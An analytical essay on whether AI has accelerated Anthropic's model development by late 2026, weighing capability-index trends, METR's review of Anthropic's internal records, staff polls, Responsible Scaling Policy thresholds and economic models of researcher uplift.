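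When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it still believed the threshold for dramatic acceleration had not been crossed. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the company could not be confident of this so soon after METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9. Part of the dispute is over how much of the acceleration AI caused, since Anthropic's threshold counts only that part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder McCandlish, who accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds the effect hard to quantify.

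### The records of late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's public index in November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from the level of OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, it would have reached about 167, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of that trend.

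The table shows the average yearly rise from each of three earlier records to Fable 5.2's score, and also to 169, the best score on the day before Fable 5.2's release.

| Starting point | Score | Points a year to Fable 5.2 | Points a year to the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.4 | 17.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 19.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154.0 | 20.5 | 15.4 |

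Between the releases of GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, progress was 1.36 times as fast as the old trend, which happens to match the speed-up estimated from coding agents. Measured only up to the day before Fable 5.2's release, it was 1.08 times as fast. The first figure is the fairer comparison because both models set new records, but Fable 5.2 beat the previous best by far more than GPT-5 had. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, but Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from a 2025 version of the index and may have changed since.

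In September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend on the public index over the previous two years at 14 points a year. That is no faster than the roughly 15 it had found at the end of 2025, although agents had spread through the labs in between. The evidence for a second acceleration on this index therefore consists mostly of a few models from the autumn of 2026, and it would be even weaker if they had all come from one company.

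Anthropic's own scale shows a clearer change. By the scores Kaplan published, Anthropic's released models gained about 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 23 a year from then to Fable 5.2. Part of the difference between this scale and Epoch AI's may come from the choice of benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's scale gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. When outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale, the model appeared to be on trend, but the conversion used Anthropic's scores, so it was not an independent test.

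METR's time horizon was a better check. Todd predicted that if Mythos Preview had made six months of progress in two, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about six hours. Opus 4.6 had done so on tasks of about one hour. Mythos Preview reached about four hours, according to figures in Naam's later article. On Todd's scale, that is roughly four and a half months of progress in two, which is faster than usual but less than Anthropic's index implied.

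### Larger models

A lab can get ahead of its trend by training an unusually large model. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. In the data behind the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold increase in compute adds about nine points. If Anthropic trained the larger model on the same amount of data, it would have used about five times as much compute, adding 6.3 points. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, so its size alone could explain the jump.

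Price is only a rough guide to a model's size, because it also depends on demand and profit margins. But Fable 5's factual knowledge also suggests that it is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that it did unusually well on a test of such knowledge, on which larger models tend to score higher.

Size explains the later models less well. Opus 5 matched Fable 5's AECI at half the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Either better methods replaced some of the size, or the smaller models learned partly from a larger model's answers.

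### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the best explanation for the acceleration of 2024, and labs have kept expanding it since. Early increases added little to total compute because reinforcement learning started as such a small share of it. If a lab uses 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 83%, and the one after that makes it 5.5 times as large. Gains that depend on such increases will slow down unless methods improve or compute becomes much more plentiful.

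On this account, progress should be fastest where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI found that it was. Agents could produce a similar pattern, because they make it easier to build the tasks and graders that reinforcement learning needs. The two explanations overlap, since a lab may be able to expand its training this quickly only because agents do some of the work.

Anthropic's internal test, CoBench, is closer to ordinary research work. A model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they were on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. A long record of such scores could show whether faster progress extends beyond tasks with simple automatic graders.

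### Longer reasoning

Models can also score higher by reasoning longer before they answer, which raises a capability index without making training more efficient. Anthropic uses each model's best setting when it calculates the AECI, so a new option to reason longer can raise the trend.

Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning wasn't the main cause of capability gains in 2026. According to The Decoder, running a standard set of ten evaluations cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also cost exactly twice as much per token, so the two models must have used similar amounts of text, yet Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Opus 5.5's lower running costs are further evidence against longer reasoning, although they could also come from more efficient chips or code.

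### Catching up and release dates

Anthropic may have appeared to accelerate because it had been behind. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on the public index, four points below Gemini 3 Pro. Closing that gap in six months would add 8 points a year to Anthropic's trend without raising the best score in the industry. Todd thought the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's jump were a fluke or catching up, along with an unusually large training run. He thought the gains from AI assistance at the time were too small to have caused it.

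By November 2026, Fable 5.2 was ahead of every other public model, so catching up could no longer explain the record scores. Release dates still matter, because labs hold some models back for months and release others soon after training. Two models that finished training far apart can therefore be released close together.

The explanations imply different best scores for November 2027. If larger models caused a one-time jump, the best score would stay a fixed distance above the old trend, at about 188. If agents keep progress at 1.36 times its old pace, it should reach about 193. These figures are too close for a single model to show which explanation is right, but a series of releases from several labs could.

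## METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic

In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal records, which might separate the effect of coding agents from that of larger models or more reinforcement learning in a way that public benchmark scores can't. Its report, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The step-by-step estimate gave a lower speedup factor of 1.3 or 1.4.

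### What METR saw and what readers can see

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on agents. METR also saw staff surveys and counts of merged code, some broken down by team. It interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

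According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. In return for providing data, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

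Even the full evidence would not have settled the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine the evidence. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would like.

### How much faster

Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering the redacted evidence, most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

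Three unreleased models were important to this result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Without them, the scores could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. Their scores stayed on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change in pace more likely.

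The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the way the index spaces them. An AECI point has no natural size, so the distance between two strong models depends on the assumed spread of difficulty among tasks. Other assumptions give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs.

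Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that this lower figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its earlier models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. In either case, part of the 1.9 would reflect a slow earlier pace. For example, if Anthropic's scores now rise by 28 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15 points but only 1.6 times a pace of 18.

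### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR considered a large acceleration surprising in principle. Ideas get harder to find, and much of a lab's progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the pace would probably require some other input to grow very fast. To attribute the speed-up to AI, METR spent much of its effort looking for that input and ruling out candidates.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute grew no faster than usual and so would have produced only the usual rate of progress. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, METR doubts that they can explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

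Several kinds of evidence suggest that AI contributed to the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another described finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". The scores also began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. According to Anthropic's own figures, as reported by Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026, but about a quarter of it under human supervision by August. Staff told METR that AI still helps mostly as an assistant, although they see early signs of independent contributions in several parts of training.

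METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The figure is subjective, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. By Kwa's formula, Anthropic's code output in the last quarter of 2025 gives a researcher uplift of only 1.6, which would make overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, so AI agents could not have doubled the pace straight away. If the pace did double in October 2025, something else caused most of the increase at first, then contributed less as AI contributed more, while the scores kept rising at roughly the same rate. The pace may also have risen gradually, with too few models to show it. Either way, the date of the change is little evidence of what drives progress a year later, and the case for 80% rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

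### The twelvefold polls

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff voted with little thought by clicking emoji in Slack. The question also concerned their own work, not how fast the company's models improve.

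The poll results are more plausible than they sound, because a large uplift for researchers implies a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. If algorithms supply 70% of progress, a true 12-fold researcher uplift would make overall progress about 3 times as fast with Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, and 2.2 times as fast with the weight of 0.4 that Anthropic's spending suggests. Earlier surveys suggest dividing self-reported uplift by 1.5 to 2.1, which would reduce the 12 to about 6 to 8. With a labour weight of 0.4, overall progress would then be 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. But nobody has tested whether this discount suits emoji polls, where colleagues can see each other's votes and enthusiasts may be more likely to vote.

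The doubling since Mythos 5 may be more reliable than either poll's figure, because consistent exaggeration would affect both polls equally. It suggests that uplift rose quickly during the summer, if mostly the same people voted in both.

### Limits over the next year, and how METR could be wrong

METR investigated whether a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments might stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of these areas. METR isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

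The finding doesn't mean that researchers could do just as well with fewer chips. Compute can account for a large share of research output without ever halting progress if Anthropic keeps buying chips fast enough. A year without obvious limits is also weak evidence about the longer term, because a lab's supply of chips for the next 12 months depends largely on orders it has already placed.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and agents may soon take over more research tasks. The AECI has also sometimes understated how much models' practical abilities improved. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores has not sped up much although AI has been solving famous open problems.

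The estimate could also be too high. METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a program or a language model can grade, such as coding exercises with tests, rather than on decisions such as which research project should get a month of computing time. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

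### Responses to the report

In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other labs how to go faster. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its scaling policy.

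thezvi found the results unsurprising and was more struck that METR's own staff had not expected them. In his view, the internal models rule out the story of a single jump at Mythos Preview. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts Anthropic less than a year from fully automated self-improvement, and he wants Congress to obtain the unredacted report. That extrapolation assumes that each further step towards automation will come as easily as the last, which METR's report does not establish.

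The philosopher Toby Ord raised the most specific objection, as Rodriguez reports. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off gain. After adjusting for this, Ord finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris describes METR's reasoning fairly, but his reply doesn't help outsiders decide between 1.4 and 2. Ord's reading also becomes harder to defend with each new model that stays on the steeper line, unless those models also came from unusually large runs.

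Others changed their minds. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, said he had been seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was persuaded that Anthropic had sped up, though he later disputed the cause.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safety measures to what the company's models can do, includes an early-warning threshold for AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring AI activity throughout its development work.

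In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

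METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

METR's numbers don't settle the dispute, because the threshold counts only acceleration that AI causes. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold of 2. With a total speed-up of 2.25, AI alone would reach the threshold. The difference between these totals is far smaller than METR's uncertainty about the total speed-up or AI's share of it, so a company that wants to stay below the threshold can defend an estimate that does. A threshold with a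 margin, such as one that applies as soon as a doubling is plausible, would be harder to argue over.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic has since said about the threshold in filings for its stock-market listing. Rodriguez writes that, in its latest filing, Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expects from its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on an updated filing, says that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold with future models but has not found any current model to exceed it. The two accounts may describe different versions of the filing. UA.News also reports that Anthropic admitted it has not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again.

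### Why METR's figure is higher than the step-by-step estimate

METR's doubling includes all causes of the speedup, whereas the step-by-step estimate of about 1.4 counts only the effect of faster researchers, with no extra chips for experiments. It is therefore fairer to compare that estimate with the part of METR's figure that comes from AI. The table shows the researcher uplift that would be required if AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed. The last two columns use the original assumptions (a labour weight of 0.55 and an algorithmic share of 50%) and the better-supported ones (0.4 and 70%).

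| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI | Uplift needed, original assumptions | Uplift needed, revised assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.24 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading, or other labs included) | 1.32 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (AECI trend) | 1.72 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 (METR's best guess) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.6 | 14 | 20 |

A total speed-up of 1.4 is consistent with Kwa's main estimates of uplift, which run from 2.3 to 2.9. For the total speed-up to match METR's best guess, researchers would have to be getting about six times as much done.

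Kwa's figures come from the second quarter of 2026, and agents have improved since. Five more months of growth at the earlier rate, about 3.2-fold a year, would raise uplift from 2.8 to 4.6 by October. The overall speed-up would then be 1.7 with the original assumptions and 1.6 with the revised ones. That would close more than half of the gap between 1.4 and 1.8.

Code counts might support an even larger rise. If the 45-fold rise in output that Mint reports for the third quarter were comparable with the earlier eightfold one, Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of 6.7, which is what the table requires for METR's best guess with the revised assumptions. The match is probably a coincidence, since the same 45-fold rise gives an uplift of 3.7 if coding and other work are complements (σ = 0.5) and 12 if they are substitutes (σ = 2), and nobody has shown how much of the new code is padding.

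Diminishing returns would make the speed-up smaller. In the Jones model, with research effort otherwise tripling every year, an uplift that climbed to 4.6 by October would make algorithms improve only about 1.5 times as fast. The overall speed-up would then be 1.2 to 1.3, no higher than the step-by-step estimate. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, either uplift is well above 4.6 or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than the model assumes.

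**A larger algorithmic share.** Anthropic's small training runs make an algorithmic share of 80% plausible, which alone would raise the estimate to 1.62. But a labour weight of 0.4 lowers it to about 1.4, so this explanation works only if the labour weight is also higher than Anthropic's accounts suggest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. Ideas and chips are useful only together, so a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is allocated separately and could have grown faster without making any final training run larger.

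Suppose Anthropic matched every increase in researcher uplift with an equal increase in experiment compute. In a rough calculation with Greenblatt's exponents, researchers would then supply 55% of the combined gain and chips 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to faster researchers. If the total speed-up were 1.9, faster researchers alone would account for a speed-up of 1.4, the same as the step-by-step estimate.

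On this account, METR and the step-by-step estimate could both be right because they concern different questions. Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips if agents hadn't created a use for them, in which case AI indirectly caused the whole gain. The difference would still matter to a regulator because limiting experiment compute would then slow the acceleration even if researchers kept their agents.

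However, Anthropic's accounts support this explanation only modestly. Its spending on research compute grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI puts the usual growth in its total compute spending at about fourfold. Only the excess over usual growth can explain an acceleration, and it comes to a factor of 1.25 after a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that speeds up research by only about 11%. The true effect could be larger, because spending is a poor measure of operations and Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of it went to experiments. But to match an uplift of 3, experiment compute would have had to grow three times as much as usual.

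The spending figures and OpenAI's staff survey suggest a labour weight near 0.4, and METR's finding of no sign of a coming bottleneck doesn't contradict them. If chips constrained progress less than Greenblatt assumes, faster researchers could explain more of METR's result. A labour weight of 0.7, the top of his range, would raise the starting estimate from 1.39 to 1.54.

Agents and reinforcement learning help most with tasks that a program can grade, so an index built mainly from such tasks will show more acceleration than one that also covers planning, judgement and long projects. The step-by-step estimate can't capture this difference because it treats capability as a single quantity and measures how fast a lab increases it.

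If progress on checkable tasks has become 2 times as fast and progress on other tasks 1.2 times as fast, an index that weights the two equally would show a speedup of 1.6 times. No lab has published a long enough series of scores on open-ended work to estimate the second figure, though Anthropic could produce such a series by running its older models on CoBench.
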